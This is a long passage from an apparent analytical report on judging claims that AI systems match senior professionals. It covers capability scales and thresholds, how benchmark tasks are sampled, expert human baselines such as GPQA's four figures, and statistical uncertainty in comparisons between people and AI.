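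Tying the threshold to impact has an advantage, because OpenAI is worried about AI research speeding up and a benchmark score doesn't measure that directly. But an assessor would have to know how much a good mid-career engineer would help each researcher, and hiring one for everybody to find out would be impractical. The answer would also depend on the company. Someone who counts as mid-career at OpenAI might be senior elsewhere, and if researchers spend most of their time waiting for computing power, even an excellent assistant will add little. Anthropic's threshold of replacing its entire research staff is also tied to one employer.

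OpenAI's framework has a cybersecurity threshold that is easier to test. *Path to Astra*, which OpenAI published in September 2026, announced that the company's model Astra had reached the Critical level, meaning that with the right tools and access it could find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. An outsider with suitable systems to attack could test this ability without knowing anything about OpenAI's engineers.

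A forum post, *OpenAI’s red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed*, objects that OpenAI certifies itself. In the system card for the earlier GPT-5.5, self-improvement was the only tracked area without outside evaluators. The post also criticises the Critical threshold for not giving a working definition of "generational improvement". It proposes that OpenAI halt when METR's time horizon at 50 percent success passes two months, with an independent body doing the evaluation. Outsiders could check this time horizon much more easily, though it would still measure tasks rather than the speed of research.

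The wording may soon change. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported in August that OpenAI was revising the framework, but the November system card still used the High and Critical thresholds.

The table sorts the scales by the kind of level they use.

| Type | Scale | Reference group | Who uses it | What a rating can hide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
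| Percentile | Levels of AGI | Adults with the relevant skill | Researchers comparing AI systems | Who counts as skilled |
| Points against a fixed standard | *A Definition of AGI* | A well-educated adult | Researchers tracking progress towards AGI | Weak areas, and any ability above the standard |
| Described ability | OECD indicators | People in general, as specialists describe them | The OECD, to inform policymakers | How much the specialists had to judge for themselves |
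| Years of experience | UK AI Security Institute's cyber levels | Practitioners, from apprentices to experts with about ten years' experience | The institute, in its tests of models | Who estimated the years, and how |
| Job equivalent | OpenAI's self-improvement threshold | A mid-career research engineer | OpenAI, to decide on safeguards | How good one employer's staff are, and what slows them down |

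### GPT-6.2 Astra on three scales

The only official rating of GPT-6.2 Astra on these scales is OpenAI's own. OpenAI rates the model's effect on research as at least as great as giving everyone a mid-career assistant, but less than that of a superhuman scientist or a fivefold speed-up.

The newer model's place on Levels of AGI has to be inferred. When OpenAI released the previous model, GPT-6 Astra, in September, it said the model likely marked the onset of AGI as defined in its charter (Franzen, 2026, *'Welcome to the AGI era'*). Morris and colleagues match the charter's definition to Exceptional AGI, so OpenAI's statement implies level 4 out of 5, and the newer model should rank at least as high. That reading is generous because the charter doesn't specify which humans a system must outperform. A system that beat the average worker at most jobs would arguably satisfy it, but would be closer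 to Competent AGI, at level 2. Without percentiles for most cognitive tasks, level 2 is much easier to defend than level 4.

The model would probably be at level 2 or 3 on the OECD's scale for social interaction. It may well read people better than ChatGPT 4o did, but it has no body either, which was one of the OECD's reasons for rating ChatGPT 4o at level 2.

Most of these differences can be reconciled, because the three scales cover different work and compare the model with different people. The ratings of GPT-6 Astra are harder to reconcile. In September, OpenAI described it as likely to outperform humans at most economically valuable work. But GPT-6.2 Astra was the first model OpenAI released that met the High threshold for self-improvement, which is set at the level of a mid-career assistant, so GPT-6 Astra had not met it.

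Both statements could be true, because "most" work allows for exceptions and OpenAI's researchers may be unusually hard to help. But research engineering consists largely of writing and testing code, which is unlikely to be a language model's weakest area.

OpenAI also had different incentives for the two ratings. A launch announcement attracts customers, which gives the company a reason to rate its model generously. Reaching the High threshold brings security requirements, which gives it a reason to demand strong evidence before concluding that a model has reached it. These incentives don't show that either rating was wrong, but they favor a higher rating in the announcement than in the threshold assessment. A customer who wanted to know in September whether GPT-6 Astra could do a research engineer's job would have learned more from the missed threshold than from the announcement.

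## Choosing tasks that represent senior work

Even within one occupation, a test result depends heavily on which tasks the assessor picks. Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam v1.1*, a results page from a company that funds and publishes benchmarks, lists four software-engineering tests on which Claude Opus 5.5 ranks first. The model scored 64.8 percent on Terminal-Bench 4.0, 48.9 percent on LibraryDesignBench, 39.3 percent on Senior SWE-bench and 16.6 percent on SWE-bench CLI. Anthropic could truthfully advertise any of these scores as the model's software-engineering result, so a buyer needs to know how well that test's tasks represent the job.

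### Sampling the work of a profession

An assessor can start by listing the profession's duties. O*NET, the American government's occupational database, contains such lists, but they can be too general to build a test from. Even its most detailed entries include "Read materials to determine needed actions" (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, *Remote Labor Index*, 2025), which nearly every office worker does. Time sheets and interviews with people who do the job give a more usable list.

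The assessor then decides how much each duty should count. For the hypothetical test of senior tax accountants, the weights and results might look like this. Importance is the partners' rating of how much a mistake would cost the client or the firm. All the numbers are invented.

| Duty | Share of working time | Share of importance | System's pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prepare and check returns | 50% | 20% | 90% |
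| Answer clients' questions | 20% | 15% | 80% |
| Review juniors' work | 15% | 20% | 60% |
| Plan ahead for clients | 10% | 25% | 40% |
| Handle disputes with the tax authority | 5% | 20% | 20% |

Weighting the pass rates by share of time gives an overall score of 75 percent. Weighting them by importance gives 56 percent, and a test made up only of returns would give 90 percent. Importance is probably the better weight for a claim about senior work, because firms keep senior people for the cases where mistakes are expensive. But it is easier to dispute, since somebody has to judge importance, while time sheets record hours.

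Next the assessor draws the tasks, ideally at random from records of past work. Asking experts for examples is quicker, but they may remember the unusual cases or write tidier ones than they get in practice. Rare duties need extra tasks. If the assessor drew 100 tasks in proportion to time, only five would be disputes, and one lucky success would raise the pass rate for disputes by 20 points. Drawing 20 tasks for each duty reduces that effect to 5 points, and the assessor can then weight each duty's results by its share of time.

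Practitioners who didn't write the tasks check them. They can judge whether each task would come up in their work and whether it supplies the information they would normally have. They should also say who would normally do it. If a senior accountant would hand the task to a junior, a good result on it is weak evidence of senior ability.

Benchmarks often depart from this procedure. For APEX-Agents, a benchmark from Mercor, professionals in investment banking, consulting and corporate law invented tasks, and Mercor then used language models to help make them harder. Brand and Burnham (2026) say in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* that it is unclear how much this made the tasks differ from ordinary work.

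Most tests of complex work use one of four kinds of task.

| Kind of task | What it captures | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Exam question | Specialist knowledge and reasoning | Deciding what to ask, and carrying a long job through |
| Certification task | The practical skill a person needs to enter an occupation | What people learn after they qualify |
| Complete paid project | Finished work that a client would accept | Clients who change their minds, colleagues, and responsibility that continues after delivery |
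| Unsolved problem | Ability beyond what any person has shown on that problem | How often the system succeeds, and work that nobody can check so exactly |

### Exam questions

Humanity's Last Exam consists of about 2,500 questions that specialists wrote on academic subjects. When Phan and colleagues published it in early 2025, the best model scored 8 percent on the full set. In November 2026, Anthropic reported in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 74.2 percent with tools. The exam's makers have also released HLE-Diamond, a refined version with 1,000 questions. The testing company Artificial Analysis measured a score of 68 percent on it for Opus 5.5 in October.

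Comparisons of scores on the exam can easily mislead. Zoom's *Humanity's Last Exam Leaderboard for Agents with Tools* warns that search engines have indexed copies of the exam, so an agent with web access may find an answer instead of working it out. Some rankings also mix scores on the full exam with the generally higher scores on its text-only questions.

A high score is good evidence of knowledge that few people have, but the model only has to answer questions that are already fully specified. An examiner could ask about the tax deadline that the agent overlooked in Anna's case, but asking about it would reveal that the deadline mattered.

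### Certification tasks

Many occupations have practical exams, in which a candidate does a piece of typical work. Their advantage for assessing claims about an AI's level is that the profession has already decided what counts as good enough. The OECD's *Assessing AI capabilities on occupational tests* describes two pilot studies that used 13 tasks from German and American exams for six occupations, including cosmetologist, dental assistant and product designer.

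In July 2022, 12 computer scientists estimated whether existing AI and robots could do each task, but no AI system took the exams. The experts' average confidence ranged from 10 to 92 percent, depending on the task. The OECD reported a consensus on nine of the 13 tasks, but it used a low threshold of seven matching answers out of 12.

Some of the disagreement came from the task descriptions. One task required a 3D computer model of a part without specifying which part, so the experts had to guess what they were rating. Tasks with short descriptions mostly got higher ratings. The experts had 35 percent confidence that a machine could give a manicure, which had a brief description, and 19 percent that it could do a chemical wave, which had a long one. A manicure may well be easier, but a brief description can also make work look simpler than it is.

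In September the OECD asked the experts to rate AI on each capability a task required. The experts found the categories unclear and the human-level benchmark ambiguous. After the first study, some of them had suggested working with job analysts and specialists from the occupations, who could have supplied the missing context.

Both studies predate ChatGPT, so the ratings are out of date. An assessor today could instead give a system the desk-based tasks, but a pass, like a licence, would show only that it met the minimum standard for entry. Testing for seniority would require the tasks that professions use to examine their experienced members, where such tasks exist.

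### Complete paid projects

The Remote Labor Index, which the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI developed, tests AI agents on work that people were paid to do. The researchers collected 550 projects, mostly from freelancers on the online marketplace Upwork, and kept 240, including animated advertisements, floor plans, sound effects and data analysis. Half took the professional more than 11.5 hours, and the average price was about $630. The agent gets the brief and the input files, and human graders then compare its work with the professional's. The automation rate is the share of projects on which a reasonable client would accept the AI's work as at least as good as the professional's.

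In October 2025 Mazeika and colleagues reported a top automation rate of 2.5 percent, achieved by an agent called Manus. By July 2026 the best result was 15.8 percent, for Claude Fable 5, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. Opus 4.8 reached 8.3 percent and GPT-5.5 reached 6.3 percent. Some early reports gave Fable 5 a rate of 16.1 percent, but according to 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026), that figure covered only 218 projects because American export controls had interrupted the testing. Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, the official ranking, gives no confidence intervals, and the difference between Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 is only five of the 240 projects.

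The testers had also improved the conditions. The first agents generally had an hour per project, while those in July had up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional applications and a second agent to criticise their work. These changes cannot have caused the whole increase, since Opus 4.5 had reached only about 4 percent after an earlier extension of the time limit. Better models probably account for much of the rest.

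Whether 15.8 percent is low or high for AI depends on what work the researchers left out. They ruled out 21 of Upwork's 64 categories of work before collecting anything. They excluded work that requires a team or contact with the client, open-ended jobs, and work whose results take time to appear, such as improving a website's search ranking. Much of a senior specialist's week would fall under these exclusions. But they also left out content writing because AI could already do many of those projects, which makes the automation rate lower than it would be for a fairer sample of freelance work.

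The projects aren't necessarily senior work either. The freelancers had worked an average of 2,341 hours on Upwork, little more than a year of full-time work, although many may have had careers elsewhere. An assessor also can't assume that longer projects are harder for AI, because the Center for AI Safety found that models did no worse on projects that had taken people longer. Models finish some coding and digital art in minutes that would take a person hours, but they fail to transcribe music that a skilled professional could write down quickly.

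### The Berkeley study

*Agents' Last Exam* (Sun, Han and colleagues, 2026), the University of California, Berkeley study in which models scored below 25 percent, tried to cover far more occupations. According to PYMNTS's *AI Agents Fail 3 Out of 4 Real Job Tasks*, Yiyou Sun, a core member of the team, wanted to test predictions that AI agents would surpass people in almost all jobs between 2026 and 2027. The team divided desk-based work into 55 fields, using the American government's classification of occupations, then asked practitioners for projects they had already completed, which yielded 1,490 tasks.

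The tasks include laying out a circuit board, finding out why a payment system is failing and marking structures on brain scans. Computer programs grade nearly all of them, usually in two steps. In a machining task, for instance, the program first checks whether the cutting tool would collide with anything. If it would, the agent gets zero, however precise the rest of its work is. Otherwise, the program measures how closely the finished surface matches the correct one.

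The best system in the paper, GPT-5.5 working in OpenAI's coding tool Codex, fully passed 24.0 percent of the public tasks. In July, The College Fix reported an average of 2.6 percent for the hardest tasks. In the paper's October version, 2.6 percent is the best result on those tasks (one task out of 38), and the average is below 1 percent.

Newer models do much better than those in the paper, which passed below 25 percent of the tasks. By late November, Gemini 4 Carbon had passed 45.9 percent of the 122 tasks in version 1.1 of Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam*, ahead of Opus 5.5 at 43.4 percent and GPT-6 Astra at 42.6 percent. But version 1.1 seems to be easier than the first version, now archived, on which Opus 5.5 passed 38.2 percent and GPT-6 Astra 34.2 percent. The fairest measure of progress is therefore the rise from roughly 24 to 38 percent, a large gain in less than half a year.

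A score of 38 percent means that a model passed 38 percent of the tasks, not that it is 38 percent of the way to matching a human professional. Another practitioner given the same files might not pass every task either. With partial credit for unfinished or flawed work, Gemini 4 Carbon's average score was 77.4 percent, though a client might not be able to use work that is three-quarters right.

The failures of an older model, Opus 4.7, are better evidence of whether it works at a senior level than its score is. Sun and colleagues attribute about three quarters of them to misunderstanding the task or choosing the wrong approach. Without specialised knowledge, the agent improvised scripts where a professional would have used the field's standard software. Knowing how people in a field normally tackle a problem is a large part of what experience teaches, so this is a serious weakness in any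 claim that the model worked at a senior level.

The study is much broader than earlier ones. By the researchers' count, Humanity's Last Exam has tasks in 20 of the study's 55 fields, GDPval in 16, the Remote Labor Index in 14, and GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, in only eight. But this breadth leaves few tasks for each profession. Version 1.1 has 19 public tasks in business and finance, two in law and one in the social sciences. One sample legal task is to calculate fees from a billing register, which a senior lawyer would probably delegate. A firm would learn very little about senior legal work from the overall pass rate.

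### Unsolved problems

The organisers of a project called First Proof gave four AI systems ten research problems that mathematicians had recently solved, before the solutions were published. Anonymous experts graded the answers. Husain (2026) reported in *AI just took the world's hardest maths test and humans won* that no system matched a top mathematician. Some answers contained false statements even though the organisers had told the systems to check their references.

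First Proof's June 2026 result covered ChatGPT 5.5 Pro and systems from three universities. It did not cover the strongest systems, because Google's Aletheia, which was built for mathematics, and the unreleased full version of Anthropic's Mythos did not take part. The result was also soon out of date. In September, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reported a score of 98 percent on Tier 4 of FrontierMath, a collection of extremely difficult mathematics problems.

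In November, AI proved two famous conjectures. The startup Physical Superintelligence ran a research system on an unreleased Anthropic model, and on the third day it found a proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture, as The Quantum Insider reported in *AI-Assisted Proof Settles Longstanding Question About Quantum Speedups*. The conjecture concerns how much less data a quantum computer has to read than an ordinary one to answer a yes-or-no question on most inputs. The other was the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed, which mathematicians had been trying to prove since 1859.

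On these two problems, AI did better than every senior specialist in the world, and an assessor doesn't need a human baseline to confirm such a result. A proof is correct if every step follows from the axioms or from earlier steps, whoever wrote it. Lean, a program that checks proofs, certified the Aaronson-Ambainis proof line by line, and experts only had to check that the statement in Lean matched the conjecture. They also read and understood the proof, according to Scott Aaronson's *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved!* Recruiting mathematicians to attempt the problem would have added nothing, because specialists had already tried for years and failed.

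It is much harder to judge from the two November proofs how AI systems would do on other problems, even in mathematics. Teams announce a proof when they find one and may not mention the problems their systems failed to solve, so two proofs don't give a success rate. First Proof was better designed in this respect, because its organisers chose ten problems beforehand and counted the failures. Running it again with the newest systems would show how reliably they do research mathematics.

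Outside mathematics, the proofs are even weaker evidence. Mathematicians had already stated both conjectures exactly, and a program could tell a correct proof from a wrong one. A tax adviser has no program that can check a plan for selling a family business. The client may be unsure what they want, the law may change, and years may pass before anyone knows whether the advice was good. A system that can prove the Riemann hypothesis probably has reasoning ability that would help with such a plan, but the proof doesn't show that it would ask the client about their children.

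### How task sets go wrong

Benchmark makers tend to choose work that they can grade. If a task can be scored only by asking a language model whether the result looks right, Sun and colleagues reject it and have its author rework it until a program can check the result. *JobBench* (2026), another test of professional work, goes further by running several agents on every candidate task and keeping the task only if the agents together met more than 90 percent of the grading criteria. This excludes tasks with impossible criteria, but it also excludes real work that no AI can yet do. Mercor's method of making tasks harder for models could distort a sample in the opposite direction.

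Another fault is to remove the ambiguity of real work and the people involved in it. The Remote Labor Index gives agents all the files they need, and its prompt includes the instruction "Do not ask any questions", although a good freelancer with a vague brief would ask several. Brand and Burnham find a similar problem in GDPval. APEX-Agents at least hides the relevant documents among duplicates and files from unrelated projects. *π-Bench* (2026) deliberately includes some ambiguity. Its tasks, for roles such as pharmacist and law trainee, leave out requirements that the agent has to work out from earlier decisions, the user's preferences or other files.

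Senior specialists are also expected to notice when a colleague is wrong. *XYEval* (2026) added misleading suggestions to tasks from existing benchmarks. On SWE-bench Verified, a test of repairing real software, Opus 4.8 fell from 90.0 to 75.5 percent and GPT-5.5 from 80.5 to 64.0, though Gemini 3.7 Flash did slightly better with bad advice on one related test. The results show that scores on tasks without such suggestions overstate how well most of these models would do in an office where people sometimes give bad advice. They don't measure the gap between a model and a senior engineer, because human engineers would presumably fall for some of the suggestions too.

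If test questions and their answers leak into a model's training data, the model may repeat an answer it could not have worked out. First Proof avoided this by using unpublished work. The Remote Labor Index keeps 230 of its 240 projects private, and the Berkeley team does the same with about nine tenths of its tasks and replaces the public ones roughly every six months. But outside practitioners can't check whether private tasks resemble their work, so they have to trust the makers or judge from the few public examples.

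### The case for narrow tasks

Benchmark makers can reply that they choose narrow tasks because only those can be scored reliably. The Remote Labor Index partly supports this. When three graders compared two AI versions of the same project, choosing either one or a tie, their agreement was 56.9 percent, compared with 33 percent for guessing. They rarely preferred opposite versions, but their verdicts were much less exact than a calculation. A broader task, such as advising a company for a year, would be harder to grade and far too expensive to repeat. If graders disagree about what good work is, a low score may be due as much to the graders as to the system.

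Brand and Burnham also expect systems that score higher on narrow tests to be more useful in practice, though more as assistants for isolated tasks than as replacements for professionals. They think that if systems mastered these tasks, professionals would spend less time doing the work themselves and more time planning, delegating and checking, as programmers already do with coding agents.

This is a good reason to use narrow tasks, but it doesn't justify basing a broad claim on them. If the accounting firm could reliably grade only the tax returns, it could report a pass rate of, say, 90 percent on work that takes up half of its senior accountants' time and makes up a fifth of their job by importance. It would have to list the other four duties as untested.

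## Recruiting experts and measuring how well they do

If a firm's AI system passes 60 percent of a set of accounting tasks, the firm knows little about the system's level until it knows how many of them its own accountants would pass. In the data behind *Measuring what Matters* (2025), a review of language-model benchmarks, 146 papers present such a human baseline and 305 do not. Kang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *HumanVQA*, checked 101 reports on benchmarks that ask questions about images. Fifty-two had no human baseline, and another 28 gave a human score without saying how many people were tested. About a fifth gave both the score and the number of people. Kang and colleagues acknowledge that the studies may still have been careful, but readers can't tell.

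In 2025 Kevin Wei and colleagues reviewed human baselines in AI evaluations and concluded that existing baselines are neither rigorous enough nor well enough documented to support comparisons between people and AI. *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (2026), by Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, including Wei, lists the main faults the review found: samples were small or chosen for convenience, people and models completed different sets of items, and researchers did not report how uncertain the results were.

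One checklist of recommendations for human baselines covers design, recruitment, testing, analysis and publication. Researchers who follow it have to state whom the baseline represents and how they found participants, give people and models the same items, keep participants motivated, and report the uncertainty. These steps are familiar to psychologists, but each is harder when the participants are supposed to be experts.

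### Finding people and keeping track of them

Researchers must first decide which experts to include. For *ABC-Bench* (2026), a biosecurity test for AI agents, they sought biologists with a relevant PhD or equivalent industry experience, at least a year of experience in molecular biology or cloning, and two years of Python programming. They also checked résumés. These requirements suit the tasks, but they would admit a new PhD graduate and exclude the head of a laboratory who has never learned to program.

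Researchers often recruit only people who are "easy to get", as Romero and colleagues put it, such as graduate students, collaborators and crowd workers. The scores may be accurate for these groups, but presenting them as the scores of a profession would be misleading.

Pay affects how hard participants try, and if they rush, the model is compared with less than their best work. *ABC-Bench* paid $200 per finished task with a five-hour limit, so a biologist who used all the time earned $40 an hour. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) drew on tests that paid professionals a bonus for succeeding and another for being faster than the other participants. A bonus for success is probably the better incentive, since a flat fee rewards a careless answer as much as a good one.

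Researchers also have to make sure that participants don't use AI, because otherwise the human baseline would partly measure the AI's performance. The *ABC-Bench* team forbade AI use, collected screenshots of participants' work and compared their answers with ones that models had written. METR's participants had their screens and audio recorded.

Estimates of how long a task takes a person can be too low if they leave out people who give up or fail. METR based its estimates on successful attempts. It started with about 460 attempts and kept 286, after removing failures, attempts on tasks it didn't need and attempts with problems such as forbidden AI use. In a hypothetical example, five engineers try a task. Two finish, in four and six hours, and three give up after ten. The geometric mean of the two successful times is 4.9 hours, so the task counts as about five hours of work, although most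 of the engineers couldn't do it in ten. The estimate therefore understates the ability of a model that completes the task.

In a test that counts correct answers, by contrast, dropping people who quit makes the profession look better than it is if those who struggle are more likely to leave. Researchers can address both problems by reporting how many people started, how many finished and what happened to the rest. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for chemical and biological tests of AI, lists the number of participants, their qualifications and how researchers recruited them among the details to report.

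### Four expert scores on GPQA

GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, shows how much these choices matter. Experts in biology, physics and chemistry wrote multiple-choice questions that are hard to answer by searching the web. Two other experts in the same field, who had a PhD or were working towards one, then tried to answer each question. People have since given at least four different figures for how well experts do on the test.

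The lowest figure is 65 percent, how often the checkers chose the writer's answer across all the questions collected. Some of those questions were flawed, so a wrong answer was not always the checker's fault.

Margondai and colleagues also report 74 percent, which excludes errors that the checkers themselves identified. In about a quarter of the cases where a checker disagreed with the writer, the checker later described having made a mistake. Adding those cases to the 65 percent gives about 74. This is a useful estimate of how many questions have a defensible answer, but it overstates the experts' performance because they get credit for questions they answered wrongly, while a model that admits a mistake still loses the point.

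The highest figure, 81 percent, comes from the same checkers on GPQA Diamond, a subset of 198 questions that most developers use. A question qualified for Diamond only if both checkers had answered it correctly, or if one had and the other had made a clear mistake. Every question therefore had at least one right answer out of two, so the checkers could not have scored below 50 percent even by guessing. Their 81 percent is partly a result of selecting questions that these same people had answered correctly.

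The remaining figure is 69.7 percent, usually rounded to 70. It is the score of experts with PhDs whom OpenAI recruited to answer the Diamond questions before it announced its model o1 in *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024). This is the best of the four figures for judging a model's score on Diamond, because the recruits had no part in selecting the questions. However, the announcement doesn't state how many experts took part, how OpenAI chose them or how long they had, and the company was using their score to show that its new model had beaten them.

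The table shows which OpenAI model first exceeded each figure on Diamond. OpenAI reported 73.3 percent for o1-preview and 77.3 percent for o1, and Margondai and colleagues give 87.7 percent for o3.

| Expert score | Who answered | Questions | First OpenAI model above it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65% | GPQA's checkers | All those collected | o1-preview, September 2024 |
| About 70% | Experts recruited by OpenAI | Diamond | o1-preview, September 2024 |
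| 74% | GPQA's checkers, leaving out mistakes they acknowledged | All those collected | o1, announced in September 2024 but not yet released |
| 81% | GPQA's checkers | Diamond | o3, December 2024 |

AI "passed the experts" in September or December 2024, depending on the baseline. The difference is only three months because models were improving so fast. At five points a year, they would have taken more than three years to go from 65 to 81 percent. Two of the four comparisons are also mismatched, because the experts answered all the questions and the models answered only the Diamond ones.

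An overall score can also hide differences between fields. In September 2024, o1 scored 92.8 percent in physics but 64.7 percent in chemistry. OpenAI cautioned that the result did not mean o1 was more capable than a PhD "in all respects".

Some later publications separate these figures from their original source or context. Artificial Analysis' *All evaluations* gives the 65 percent figure for Diamond. Inspect Evals' *GPQA*, a page from a British government library of AI tests, gives 65 percent in its introduction and later credits 69.7 percent to "the paper", though that figure is OpenAI's. OpenAI's *Evaluating AI’s ability to perform scientific research tasks* (2025) puts an "expert baseline of 70%" beside GPT-4's score from November 2023, ten months before OpenAI announced the results of its own recruits.

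Such slips can change whether a model is judged to match the experts. In December 2025 Inspect Evals measured GPT-5.1 at 65.2 percent on Diamond, in a run that took two minutes and probably left the model little room to reason. That score is level with the experts by the first figure on the page and below them by the second. The choice of figure no longer matters for the best models. Vals AI's *GPQA Diamond* lists a top score of 95.45 percent as of September 2026, well above all four baselines, and the company no longer runs the test on new models.

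GPQA also has a baseline from skilled participants who had or were pursuing a PhD in a different field from the question's. They scored 34 percent, even with web access. "PhD-level" on this test could therefore mean anything from 34 to 81 percent, unless the speaker specifies whose PhD and in what field.

### The margin of error

Even a well-chosen group gives only an estimate of how well experts score on average. Suppose ten experts average 70 percent on a test, with a standard deviation of 15 points, which describes how far individual scores typically lie from the average. Another ten experts would probably get a somewhat different average. The standard error estimates how much the average varies between groups of ten, and it equals 15 divided by the square root of 10, or 4.7 points. Multiplying this by 2.26, a factor that allows for the small sample, gives 10.7 points, so the 95 percent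 confidence interval for the experts' true average runs from about 59 to 81 percent.

A range that wide would contain three of the four GPQA figures and almost reach the fourth. With forty experts and the same spread, the range would narrow to between 65 and 75 percent. Halving the margin takes about four times as many people, so few researchers do it.

Models are much cheaper to test repeatedly than experts. Epoch AI keeps the standard error of its GPQA scores for models at around 2 to 3 points, so most of the uncertainty in a comparison with the ten experts would come from the human scores. Many reports show error bars for the models but only a plain line for the humans, which omits the larger error.

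Sampling error in the human average is sometimes too small to matter. The scores of Barton's twelve junior accountants varied so much that their average of about 37 percent is uncertain by at least 12 points either way. But Claude Opus 5 had a perfect score, so testing twelve different junior accountants would hardly have changed the conclusion. The uncertainty would have mattered if the model had scored 45 percent, which is within 12 points of the average.

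A margin of error accounts for chance differences in who took part, but not for recruiting the wrong people. If only doctoral students answer an advertisement for biologists, testing a thousand of them gives a precise average for doctoral students that may be wrong for more experienced biologists.

### The average expert, the best expert and the committee

A researcher who has tested ten experts could report their average score, the best individual score or the answers they gave as a group, which are very different standards. The table continues the illustration, assuming that scores follow a bell curve with an average of 70 percent and a standard deviation of 15 points.

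| People tested | Expected best, in standard deviations above the average | Expected best score |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 78% |
| 5 | 1.16 | 87% |
| 10 | 1.54 | 93% |

The experts are equally good in all three rows, but a larger group is more likely to include someone exceptional, or someone lucky on the day. A model that scored 85 percent would beat the average expert and probably the better of two, but would score slightly below the expected best of five. A claim that a model beat the best expert tested therefore means little unless we know how many experts were tested.

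In *ChemExplain* (Chen, Baker and colleagues, 2026), eight chemists answered 600 multiple-choice questions about which part of a molecule or reaction best explains an observed effect. They averaged 73.3 percent, and the best scored 80.0 percent. Their most popular answer to each question was correct 99.7 percent of the time. GPT-5.4 scored 76.7 percent on the same questions, which was above the average chemist, below the best and far below the eight combined. Any of these three comparisons could have made a headline, but Chen and colleagues intended the chemists' scores mainly as a guide to how hard the questions were.

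Voting helped so much because the chemists made different mistakes. Two or three of them were wrong on 414 questions, and on 321 of those they did not choose the same wrong answer. Repeated answers from one model are less independent. On GPQA Diamond, taking the most common of 64 answers raised o1's score only from 77.3 to 78.0 percent.

Some published group scores are more generous than a vote because they count a task as solved if any member of the group solved it. *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed (updated)* cites a study of ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles, in which crowd workers averaged 64 percent on the public evaluation tasks. Ten workers attempted each task, and 99 percent of the tasks were solved by at least one of them. The higher figure shows that nearly all the puzzles are solvable, but it doesn't measure how well a committee of ten would do, because the committee would also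 have to work out which member was right.

The General-Purpose AI Policy Lab, which forecast that AI would reach the level of a "top performer" by October 2027, treats these standards as separate levels. On its scale, the average domain expert is at 2.54, a committee of such experts at 2.97 and a top performer at 4.53. GPT-5 is at 2.81, between the average expert and the committee. Most groups' levels are based on only two to four scores. One of the top-performer scores, for a mathematics test, comes from a single three-time gold medallist at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and one expert score is an estimate by a benchmark's makers.

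The average senior specialist is the natural standard for a claim that a system works at that level, because a firm that hires a senior specialist can expect roughly average performance. A committee is a better comparison where professionals already decide together, as when several doctors discuss a difficult cancer case. But few senior tasks are multiple-choice questions that a committee can settle by vote. Colleagues have to discuss a draft, and in Burgman's workshops an expert's standing in the group was not reliably linked to how often that expert was right.

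### Why few seniors take these tests

Senior specialists have little reason to take a benchmark test. Most already have well-paid jobs, and a fee that attracts a doctoral student may be less than a law partner charges for an hour. GPQA paid its experts nearly $100 an hour on average and still found it hard to recruit people with deep expertise, who often need to be interested in the project before they will take part.

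The hypothetical accounting test has 200 client files, each taking up to two working days, so completing it once could take 400 working days. Ten accountants would each have to give up eight weeks. At $100 an hour, their time would cost $320,000. Their firms would probably lose more than that in fees, so most would send someone junior.

Benchmark makers employ senior professionals, but often to write tasks and grade answers rather than to take the test. *APEX-Agents* (2026) lists 256 contributors with an average of 12.9 years of experience, including former consultants, investment bankers and corporate lawyers. According to Margondai and colleagues, the professionals who wrote and graded GDPval's tasks averaged fourteen years. A company can truthfully advertise the involvement of such experts even if none of them took the test. Their experience may improve the tasks, but it doesn't show how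 well they would perform on the test themselves.

Experts' estimates of how long a task takes cannot replace a measurement. Mercor had 96 of the *APEX-Agents* tasks done from scratch by experts who had neither written nor reviewed them. The tasks were expected to take 1.70 hours each on average but took 1.37, so the estimates were about a quarter too high. The exercise also uncovered minor faults in a tenth of the tasks.

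One way round the shortage is to use work that seniors have already done. The 200 client files would come with the accounts the ten firms prepared last year, and an assessor could compare these with the system's accounts without taking up any senior accountant's time. But the original accountants may have known the client for years and had a colleague correct their drafts. The system would then be compared with a firm's finished product, which is a higher standard than the work of one senior accountant alone.

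If an assessor can't recruit senior specialists, the claim has to be limited to the kinds of people who took part. The General-Purpose AI Policy Lab wanted to separate second-year doctoral students from senior researchers but found too little consistently labelled data, so its term "domain expert" covers both. Someone who reads that AI has passed the level of domain experts may picture a professor, when many of the people tested could have been doctoral students.

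The chemistry study suggests that seniors would not necessarily have scored higher than the juniors, and that how a senior compares with a model depends on whether the questions fall within the senior's field. One of the eight chemists was a faculty member with more than 15 years of experience, whose overall score of 71.7 percent was slightly below the group's average. On the 340 questions he placed within his own field, he scored 94.1 percent and GPT-5.4 scored 70.6 percent. On the other 260, he scored 42.3 percent and the model scored 84.6 percent.

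He is only one person, and he decided which questions were outside his field, so he may have put some there because he found them hard. GPT-5.4 is also no longer among the strongest models. Still, he led by more than 20 points on questions in his speciality and trailed by five when the test mixed them with questions from everyone else's. Senior specialists have usually spent their careers narrowing their field, which puts them at a disadvantage on a broad test. A firm that wants to know whether a system matches its tax specialist should compare the two on tax questions.

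Including seniors in the sample would also help to check the test itself, since an assessor who tests only juniors cannot tell whether scores rise with experience. If accountants with twenty years of practice do no better than accountants with two, either experience adds little to this kind of work or the tasks leave out what it adds. In both cases, a model could match the seniors' score without doing anything a junior could not.

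## Giving people and AI comparable conditions

After recruiting suitable experts, an assessor has to decide what they may use, how long they get and whom they may ask. An accountant will probably do worse working from memory on an unfamiliar screen than at her own desk, and an AI system will do worse if it cannot open a client's scanned receipts. If only one side faces such an obstacle, it accounts for some of the gap between their scores.

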